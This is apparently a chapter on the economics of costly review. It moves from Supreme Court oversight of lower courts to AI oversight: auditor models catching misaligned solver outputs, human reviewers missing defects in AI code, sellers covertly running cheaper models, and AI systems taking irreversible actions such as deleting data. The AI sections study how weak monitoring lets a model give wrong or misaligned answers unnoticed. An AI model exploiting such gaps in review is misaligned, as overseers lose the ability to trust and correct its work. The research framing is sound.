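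If a sample contains too many reviewed cases, compliance can appear lower where review is more likely, even when it isn't. Suppose lower courts comply in 80 per cent of both important and routine cases. The Supreme Court reviews 20 per cent of the violations in important cases, 2 per cent of those in routine cases, and no compliant decisions. A researcher who collects every reviewed case but only one in ten of the others will find 59 per cent compliance in important cases and 77 per cent in routine ones. If Klein and Hume's sample has this problem, their main result is weaker than it looks, and true compliance was higher than 78.7 per cent.

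### Which rulings the Supreme Court reviews

The evidence on the principal's behaviour fits the models better. In Klein and Hume's sample, the odds of review were about nine times as high for a violation as for an otherwise similar compliant ruling.

Cameron and colleagues tested their model on 273 search rulings that the losing side had appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986. The Court was conservative throughout, and its approach to searches was fairly stable. The researchers scored how intrusive each search was from its visible facts, so they left out probable cause.

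| Lower court's ruling | Chance of review, less intrusive search | Chance of review, more intrusive search |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the evidence | About zero | About zero, rising to 15% for the most intrusive |
| Excludes it, liberal judge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Excludes it, more conservative judge | About 50% | About 18% |

The gap between the first row and the other two is large and statistically clear. It fits the "Nixon goes to China" proposition, under which a conservative higher court never needs to check a liberal court's conservative rulings, but justices who simply reviewed outcomes they disliked would produce much the same gap. The fall from 50 to 18 per cent is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the justices combine the visible facts with what they know of the judge, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

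The 50 per cent figure probably overstates how closely the Court watches such rulings. When a court excludes evidence, the government loses and can choose to appeal only its strongest cases. Under Chief Justice Burger, the Court agreed to hear 7 per cent of all the search cases that reached it.

The justices may also watch some courts more closely than others. Lindquist, Haire and Songer, in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, find that the Court allocates its limited reviews based on its recent dealings with each court of appeals, that court's dissent and reversal rates, and the conflict between that court's goals and the justices'. In Klein and Hume's smaller sample of search cases, a court's recent reversals didn't help predict review.

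### When more disagreement brings less review

Carrubba and Clark (2012) argue in *Rule Creation in a Political Hierarchy* that when lower courts also write legal rules, the Supreme Court does not always review a lower court more often the more the two disagree. In their model, a lower court decides the case and announces a rule, such as how intrusive a search must be before courts exclude the evidence. The higher court can see the rule but not the facts, and it cares about both the rule and the outcome.

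When the two courts are fairly close, the higher court can tolerate the lower court's rule but may doubt the outcome, so it sometimes reviews the case. As the lower court moves further away, the higher court has more reason to reverse the outcomes it reviews. Further away still, the lower court concedes enough to avoid review. At even greater distances, it may risk a rule that the higher court dislikes enough to take the case and replace it, even while agreeing with the outcome. As distance grows, the chance of review should therefore fall and then rise, while the share of reviewed cases that end in reversal should rise and then fall.

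Carrubba and Clark looked for both patterns in 9,485 appeals court decisions from 1925 to 1996, of which the Supreme Court had reviewed 1,854, and corrected for the large share of reviewed cases. They measured the ideological distance between the Supreme Court's median justice and the median judge on each appeals panel, which ranged from 0 to 0.83. They estimate that the chance of review is lowest at a distance of about 0.44. As the distance grows, the estimated chance that a reviewed ruling is reversed rises from about 40 to nearly 55 per cent and then falls to about 35.

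The estimates behind these curves are imprecise. The terms that bend each curve back are only about 1.5 times their standard errors for review and 1.3 times for reversal, so a steady trend could also fit the data.

### Do dissents work as alarms?

Carrubba and Clark also found that a dissent raises the chance of review from 2 to 9 per cent for a panel at an average distance from the Supreme Court. It raises the chance of reversal after review from 52 to 60 per cent. Beim and colleagues cite earlier studies that link review to dissents, interest groups' briefs and requests from the solicitor general.

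This supports the idea that the justices respond to alarms, although judges may also dissent more often in cases that would have interested the justices anyway. It doesn't test the more surprising prediction that alarms have less effect when they are common. A study of that prediction would have to compare dissents by judges who differ in how readily they dissent, but Carrubba and Clark record only whether anyone dissented.

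The threat of a dissent should also deter violations. Klein and Hume describe a 1998 study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller of cases in which federal agencies had interpreted statutes. Under Supreme Court doctrine, judges were supposed to defer to the agencies. Judges were more willing to defer against their own leanings when the panel was ideologically divided, as if they feared a colleague would expose them. But the Supreme Court was conservative at the time, so this fear should have affected liberal judges most, and Cross and Tiller found the opposite. The colleague may instead have persuaded them, or the majority may have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

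Klein and Hume also discuss a study by Steven Van Winkle (1997) of the full appeals court, which can rehear cases decided by a panel of its judges. Judges from the court's ideological minority followed their own leanings more often when they had allies on the panel. When outnumbered on a panel, they were less likely to dissent than judges from the court's majority. Klein and Hume read this as a sign that judges try to avoid reversal by their own court, but note that other explanations are possible.

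### Do violations occur in close cases?

If small stakes protect the agent from review, violations should be common near the principal's threshold, where she loses little from a violation. Klein and Hume recorded how strongly the facts of each case pointed to one outcome in the Supreme Court, which roughly measures distance from the threshold, but they used it only as a control. With other factors at typical values, lower courts were about 30 percentage points more likely to comply in the clearest cases than in the closest ones.

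The argument about small stakes predicts this, but there are less interesting explanations. A judge who sincerely wants to follow the Supreme Court will more often guess wrong in a close case. The researchers will also guess wrong more often in close cases, so they will count as violations some rulings that the justices would have upheld.

Such mistakes shouldn't consistently favour the judge's own politics. In *The Hierarchy of Justice*, Songer, Segal and Cameron found that the courts of appeals responded strongly to changes in the Supreme Court's search-and-seizure policy, but that judges' ideology also had a strong effect of its own. Some violations therefore probably reflect what the judges wanted. Those judges may still respond to the threat of reversal, because, as Carrubba and Clark point out, lower courts whose preferences are further from the Supreme Court's will choose rules further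 from its wishes whether or not they anticipate its response.

A full test would also need to measure how much the lower court cared about each case. None of these studies does this, so the claim about unequal stakes is less well tested than the claims about whom the Supreme Court reviews.

### Audits at a rate chosen by researchers

Review and compliance affect each other, but an experiment can avoid this problem by setting the chance of review at random. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied village road projects in Indonesia. Villages chosen at random learned in advance that government auditors would examine their project, and less money went missing there than in villages that faced the usual risk of an audit. Some money still went missing, so even the certainty of an audit didn't bring full compliance.

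For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues sent randomly chosen taxpayers in Denmark letters that threatened an audit. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties had already reported to the tax authority, where there was little evasion to deter.

These experiments are better evidence than the court studies that people respond to the threat of review, but they leave out the principal's decision whether to review. In the running example, if an experimenter raised the review rate from 10 to 40 per cent, the agent's cutpoint would rise from 0.09 to 0.53. A review would then be worth only about 0.08 to the principal, so she would choose to review only 8 per cent of liberal rulings. The experiment would correctly measure how the agent responds to a 40 per cent chance of review, but the principal would not maintain that rate unless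 she had committed to it.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can include both sides by having one participant pay to inspect another. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) tested Tsebelis's claim that heavier penalties reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Inspections fell when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis claimed, but violations fell too. One possible reason is that participants differ in how much they mind inspecting, as in the earlier calculation with a variable review cost.

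Nosenzo and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for violations with bonuses for compliance. The effect of each depends on who receives the fine and who pays the bonus. In the earlier inspection game, where a review costs 2 and a violation costs the principal 10, the equilibrium violation rate was 20 per cent. If the principal also collected a fine of 6 from each violator she caught, she would have more reason to inspect, and the rate would fall to 2/16, or 12.5 per cent. If she instead paid a bonus of 2 to each agent she found complying, inspections would cost her more, and the rate would rise to 4/12, or 33 per cent.

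In the experiment, fines reduced violations, as the theory predicts. Bonuses did much less harm to compliance than predicted. The theory therefore seems to predict responses to punishment better than responses to rewards. The basic inspection game makes every violation equally harmful, so these results can't show whether agents exploit cases in which the principal has little at stake.

### Compliance without a threat

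Some judges comply simply because they agree with the Supreme Court. Klein and Hume doubt that this explains all compliance, because judges differ widely in their views on searches and still comply at high rates. Judges also share a legal training, and most want to reach decisions that other lawyers would consider sound. Following precedent is part of sound legal work, so that motive alone would produce a lot of compliance.

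Following precedent also saves time, because a busy judge can decide a case the way courts have usually decided similar ones. This may help explain why compliance held up as caseloads grew, since a heavier caseload weakens the threat of review but makes following precedent more attractive. When earlier researchers asked judges about reversal, appeals court judges said they didn't much mind it, and district judges said they gave little weight to how the court above might respond. But judges may be reluctant to admit that they fear reversal, and some observers of the courts report that judges dislike it a great deal.

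Respect for precedent can't fully explain why lower courts comply with the Supreme Court. In *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Westerland, Segal and colleagues examined more than 10,000 later treatments of 500 Supreme Court decisions. Appeals courts treated a precedent much more harshly when the current Supreme Court was ideologically distant from the one that had set it. Judges who simply applied precedent would have no reason to do this. The pattern is consistent with fear of reversal, but also with judges believing they have a duty to anticipate how the current justices would rule.

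*Understanding Judicial Hierarchy* offers another way to distinguish between the explanations. If judges apply the law in good faith, whatever their policy preferences, then ideological disagreement between courts shouldn't affect how often the higher court reverses. Carrubba and Clark's results suggest that it does, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

Professional norms and the threat of review can also work together. Suppose the agent in the running example loses 0.2 from every violation, reviewed or not, because his colleagues disapprove or he feels guilty. He would comply up to 0.2 even if the principal never reviewed anything. The norm and the threat together raise his cutpoint to about 0.37, from 0.22 under the threat alone, and she reviews about 15 per cent of his liberal rulings instead of 22. If the loss were 0.8, he would comply in every disputed case and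 she would never review. Strong norms would therefore produce the high compliance and very few reviews that researchers observe in the federal courts. Norms can also deter violations that the threat of review can't, because the agent's loss doesn't depend on how much the principal cares about the case.

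## Oversight of AI systems whose work is costly to check

Someone who asks an AI model to write a program is in much the same position as a higher court, because she has to read or test the finished code to learn whether it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes trials of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved the task only 44 per cent of the time.

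Several 2026 papers treat AI oversight as costly review, but they disagree about whether the review is supposed to change the conduct of the model, the seller or the human reviewer.

### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to two language models in training. The *solver* produces an answer, which is either aligned (what the human principal wants) or misaligned. The *auditor* can send the answer for a closer examination that determines which it is. The principal sets the rewards of both models, so the auditor is a delegated reviewer.

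Here, saying that a reward gives a model an incentive to do something means only that training on that reward makes the behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to reason about rewards.

The solver gains an extra Ω from a misaligned answer, where Ω represents the pull towards persuasive but wrong answers that earlier training can leave behind. If an audit catches the answer, the solver loses *g*. When the probability of an audit is *q*, the solver does better by giving an aligned answer if *qg* is larger than Ω.

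The auditor earns *C* for each misaligned answer it catches, loses *f* for each false alarm and pays *a* for every audit. If a share *p* of the answers are aligned, an audit is worth (1 − *p*)*C* − *pf* − *a* to the auditor. Setting both sides' gains to zero gives the mixed equilibrium:

*q* = Ω/*g* and *p* = (*C* − *a*)/(*C* + *f*).

Suppose Ω is 0.4, *g* is 2, *C* is 1, *f* is 0.25 and *a* is 0.1. The auditor then examines 20 per cent of answers, and 72 per cent of answers are aligned. Doubling the solver's penalty to 4 reduces auditing to 10 per cent because, as in the basic inspection game, a better-behaved solver would leave the auditor less to find. The aligned share stays at 72 per cent because the solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula for *p*. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 2 would increase the aligned share to 84 per cent.

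Agarwal and colleagues credit this result to Tsebelis and don't claim the formula is new. If false alarms cost nothing, the misaligned share is *a*/*C*, the same ratio of review cost to harm as in the basic inspection game.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, if an audit costs more than the auditor gains from catching misalignment, the auditor never audits and the solver always misaligns. Such cases correspond to violations that are too small to review. But Agarwal and colleagues analyse one question at a time, so they don't derive a compliance limit across questions with different stakes.

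Honest mistakes can give the auditor a reason to keep auditing. In an extension of the model, the solver sometimes errs even when it tries to be right, and the audit sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Suppose one in five answers draws a negative verdict even when the solver always tries. With the other numbers unchanged, a catch reward above 1.5 makes it worthwhile to audit every answer, and a large enough penalty then keeps the solver aligned. This is a pure equilibrium, but auditing every answer takes a lot of resources.

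### Why the rewards change during training

The principal most prefers aligned answers with no audits. That outcome is never an equilibrium while Ω is positive, because an unaudited solver gains from misalignment. She could choose rewards that place the mixed equilibrium close to her preferred outcome, but two models that learn gradually may cycle around that equilibrium and never settle at it.

Agarwal and colleagues try to exploit this gradual adjustment. A controller picks a set of rewards and holds it fixed while both models adapt. It then measures the results on the principal's own scale and picks the next set. If the rewards change before the models have drifted too far, they might stay near an outcome that no fixed rewards could sustain. The changes can't come too quickly, though. In a test that gave every version the same total training, the one that switched rewards most often did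 worst.

### The programming experiments

To test the idea, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for writing code, as a solver and an auditor. The solver either abstained or wrote a Python program. The auditor either abstained or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. A standard set of tests then showed whether the program was correct.

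The principal's score was 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught wrong program. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards over 80 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues count a wrong program as a hallucination because the solver could have abstained.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
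|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The fall from 59.8 to 28.6 per cent is the 52 per cent reduction in the paper's abstract.

Much of the drop in hallucinations came from abstaining. The solver was fairly good at choosing when to abstain. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed 86 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent of all problems. But the comparison is skewed in favour of the changing rewards, because the solver trained alone and the one with rewards of 0 or 1 earned nothing for either abstaining or writing a wrong program, and so had no reason to abstain. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a lone solver a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained 97.5 per cent of the time, which brought its hallucination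 rate down to 1 per cent.

The run with fixed default rewards is the closest test of the theory. Partway through, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming common, which left too little reason to audit. Yet about 60 per cent of the solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end. The default rewards also penalized the auditor 2 points for an invalid test and gave it only 1 for a catch, which may be a better explanation. Once the auditor had almost stopped auditing, the solver received 0.1 whether it wrote a wrong program or abstained, so nothing deterred it from guessing.

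On 400 newer problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer problems, and it scored worse on the principal's scale than the untrained model because it abstained so often.

Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the gap. By the end, the controller rated all eight sets of rewards almost equally, which suggests that no single set was responsible for the improvement. Comparing the controller with random switching between rewards would show whether its choices mattered or only the variety of rewards.

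### Accurate AI and inattentive reviewers

Human reviewers face a problem similar to the auditor's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself or give it to an AI system and choose how carefully to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. The AI in this model has no aims and doesn't respond to checking. The conflict is between the worker, who has to do the checking, and her employer, who bears most of the harm from a missed error.

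In the paper's main numerical example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and a worker doing the task by hand 75 per cent of the time. Two workers each count the effort of doing the task by hand as a loss of 1.5, on a scale where success is worth 14 more than failure to them and 26 more to the employer. Both prefer to delegate to the AI. The first would find only 17 per cent of the AI's errors at full effort. She doesn't check at all, and her success rate falls from 75 to 65 per cent. The second would find 67 per cent at full effort. She checks fairly carefully, and her success rate rises to about 81 per cent.

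Small differences between workers can also produce large differences in behaviour. The worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing. A slight improvement in her checking can make her switch from one to the other.

With the same numbers, the better checker stops checking once the AI succeeds more than about 94 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, she would check again only if success were worth about 69 to her instead of 14, and at 99.9 per cent, only if it were worth about 670. Total success may still rise because the AI makes so few errors, but an employer who wants human checking has to pay more for it as the AI improves.

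The amount an employer must pay a supervisor to check an AI's answers depends on what the payment rewards. Suppose checking an answer takes $1 worth of the supervisor's time and would reveal any error, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final result is right. If one AI answer in ten is wrong, the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, it must be at least $1,000, and she would collect it almost every time even if she never checked. A bounty for each error found would have to be just as large, but the employer would pay it only when she found an error, so the average cost per answer would stay at $1. The bounty would also give her a reason to report errors that aren't there.

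Another remedy is to plant known errors in the AI's work. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by David Rahman showing that deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. With planted errors, the reviewer's chance of finding something no longer depends on how good the AI has become, but someone has to make the errors convincing and remove any the reviewer misses.

### What reviewers catch

In the court models, a review reveals all the facts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how far this holds for people who check AI-written code. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding assistant. In two tasks, the assistant's code was wrong but passed the visible checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

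Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the assistant to look over its own code, and wouldn't necessarily expose the error. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect and failed to recognise it. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 about 79 per cent of the time.

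Imperfect review weakens the threat of reversal in two ways. The principal gains less from each review, so she reviews less often, and each review is less likely to catch a violation. In the running example, where the principal sees only the ruling, if a review exposes a violation only 39 per cent of the time, she reviews 12 per cent of liberal rulings instead of 22 per cent, and the agent's cutpoint falls from 0.22 to about 0.04.

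Real reviewers may do better than these participants. The defects were planted as a test, and the detection rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Advanced programmers found 57 per cent of the defects and beginners found 17 per cent. The detection rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results.

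A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. The principal in the court models also saves her reviews for the cases that matter most. But the interview evidence is self-reported. The experiment didn't vary the stakes, and one participant said afterwards that the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

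### Paying the seller by results

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) treat the company that sells access to the AI as the agent. The company may secretly run a cheaper model than the customer is paying for. The customer gets a free but rough signal of quality, such as the answer's length, and can pay for a proper inspection. Her contract specifies which signals lead to an inspection and how much she pays the company after each result. Payments can't be negative, so the worst penalty for the company is not getting paid.

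In the simplest example, a good model costs the company 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad one costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free signal is uninformative, and an inspection costs 1. To get the good model, the customer must spend 1 on the inspection and pay the company 1, so the inspection uses up the gain of 1 that the trade could have created.

Random inspection seems to solve this. If the customer inspects one answer in ten and pays 10 when it passes, the company still covers its costs on average, and she keeps 0.9. If she inspects one in a hundred and pays 100, she keeps 0.99. This is Becker's argument for rare checks and heavy penalties, with rewards in place of punishments. No contract is best, because she can always do better by inspecting less often.

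Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose two limits, either of which restores a best contract. Either the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate, or the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one. In the example, the second limit brings her gain back to zero. To keep the company honest while inspecting half the time, she would have to pay 2 for every good answer, its full value, and cover the cost of the inspections too. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection can still help in other cases.

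### An AI system that can ask for review

The agent can also alert the overseer himself. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), an AI system proposes an action and then either carries it out or asks the human first. If it asks, she can trust it or oversee it, and she incurs the cost of oversight only if she oversees.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, which the operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it isn't. Her expected gain is therefore 49, so she is inclined to let the robot proceed. Asking her carries a penalty of 100.

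If the operator treats a request as routine, she will approve it, so the robot does best to avoid the cost of asking and go ahead, and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she stops the grab when it asks. Even with a 50% chance that the operator would want the grab anyway, Tong finds that this shared understanding is worth an average of 96 per proposal.

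The robot and the operator share the same rewards in this model, so they have no disagreement that a penalty could settle. The operator also can't stop a robot that doesn't ask. The model shows how an honest system can get a reviewer's attention, but a system with different aims could stay silent. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn by watching what happens, though in the warehouse she would be learning from accidents. She would learn quickly, because 90 per cent of the hazardous grabs end with a fallen stack or a dropped item.

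### What counts as a penalty for a model

A judge finds reversal unpleasant and can anticipate it. The penalty for Agarwal and colleagues' solver is instead an adjustment to its weights that makes the punished behaviour less likely.

This gives a principal some advantages over a higher court. A model has no life tenure or limited wealth to protect it from a large penalty. Training might also remove the disagreement, whereas a court can't train a judge to want different outcomes. If Ω fell to zero, aligned answers with no audits would become an equilibrium.

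But a larger penalty in the reward table doesn't always have a larger effect on training. The training method in these experiments scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. If the answers to a problem receive only two different rewards, widening the gap between those rewards may not change the update at all.

Penalties may also disappear after training. If nobody updates an AI model once it is in use, it faces no penalty for being reversed, and in the court models an agent that faces no penalty violates in every disputed case. Any restraint the AI model shows must then come from its earlier training, which works more like a professional norm than a threat. Like a norm, that training can prevent violations too small to review, but only if its effects carry over to situations unlike those in training.

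### Fixing the review rate in software

A program can select answers for review at random, regardless of what a review costs. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a system that sends every answer the auditor flags to a more expensive judge, such as a human. It also sends each unflagged answer to the judge with a fixed probability. The program makes this random selection after the solver and auditor have finished, so neither can adapt to it. Even an auditor that never flags anything can't hide errors completely, because the judge may still review those answers.

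When the review rate is fixed, the size of the penalty matters again. In the earlier example, if the judge is always right and the auditor flags nothing, randomly reviewing just over 20 per cent of answers deters misalignment when the solver's penalty is 2, and just over 10 per cent is enough when the penalty is 4. Deterrence also doesn't depend on the solver believing a promise, because the solver is trained under the actual review rate.

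The commitment holds only as long as the principal leaves the program alone. Whoever pays for the judge will be tempted to lower the review rate once errors become rare, just as the higher court is tempted to skip reviews. Saig and colleagues note that a customer's promise to inspect at a certain rate may be hard to enforce. Software can guarantee that an answer reaches a human reviewer, but not that the reviewer will do more than glance at it before approving it.

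### Cheaper automated review

If AI systems can review the work, the review cost may fall sharply. In the running example, cutting the highest review cost from 1 to 0.1 would raise the agent's cutpoint from 0.22 to about 0.62, and the compliance limit from 0.443 to about 0.75. Even a poor reviewer could be worth having at that cost. One that missed 61 per cent of violations, as participants in the coding study did, would sustain compliance up to about 0.30.

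Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence that a smaller model can review a larger one's work. When they paired the solver with an auditor less than half its size, the pair still ended training with a positive score on the principal's scale. But programs are unusually easy to check, because running them shows clearly whether they work. The auditor may also miss the same errors the solver misses. Agarwal and colleagues cite research finding that similar models make correlated errors, which undermines this kind of oversight.

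Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, doubts that automation will relieve human reviewers in fields such as patent examination and peer review, where correctness can't be tested mechanically and a person must answer for the result. An AI reviewer can also be wrong, so someone has to check its verdicts, and anyone who approves them unread is certifying work that no accountable person has reviewed.

The other difficulty is volume, because AI makes submissions easier to produce as well as to check. In Naito's model, if the total work of reviewing grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity delays the moment when reviewers fall behind by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the work by 95 per cent delays it by 11.4 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting the flow of submissions. His growth rates are assumptions, and the argument fails if the efficiency of automated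 review keeps rising as fast as the work grows.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A higher court can admit evidence that a lower court excluded, but it is harder to undo an AI system's deletion of a database or a payment it has sent. Jarmak describes an incident in which the system could reach both the original data and the recovery data, so a single failure could destroy both.

The threat of later review is weaker when a violation cannot be fully undone, because the principal gains less by correcting it and the agent keeps more of what he wanted. In the running example, if a reversal could undo only half of the effects, the compliance limit would fall from 0.443 to about 0.25, even if the principal knew the facts. If nothing could be undone, she would have no reason to review the work afterward unless she wanted to learn from the review or had committed to punishing violations.

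Penalising a model in training can change its future behaviour even when the damage it has already done is permanent, although this helps little if its first violation is catastrophic.

The alternative is to review actions before they take effect. As with rulings that have no force until the principal approves them, the agent could never gain from a violation, but many harmless actions would wait for review or never happen. Jarmak also warns that some review steps are only advisory, because the system can still act after a reviewer records a rejection. The system must be unable to carry out the action without approval.

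Finding errors doesn't guarantee that anyone can repair them, even when the action is reversible. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the solver trained with changing rewards received the auditor's feedback and could revise its program. It corrected 10 wrong programs but broke 13 correct ones.
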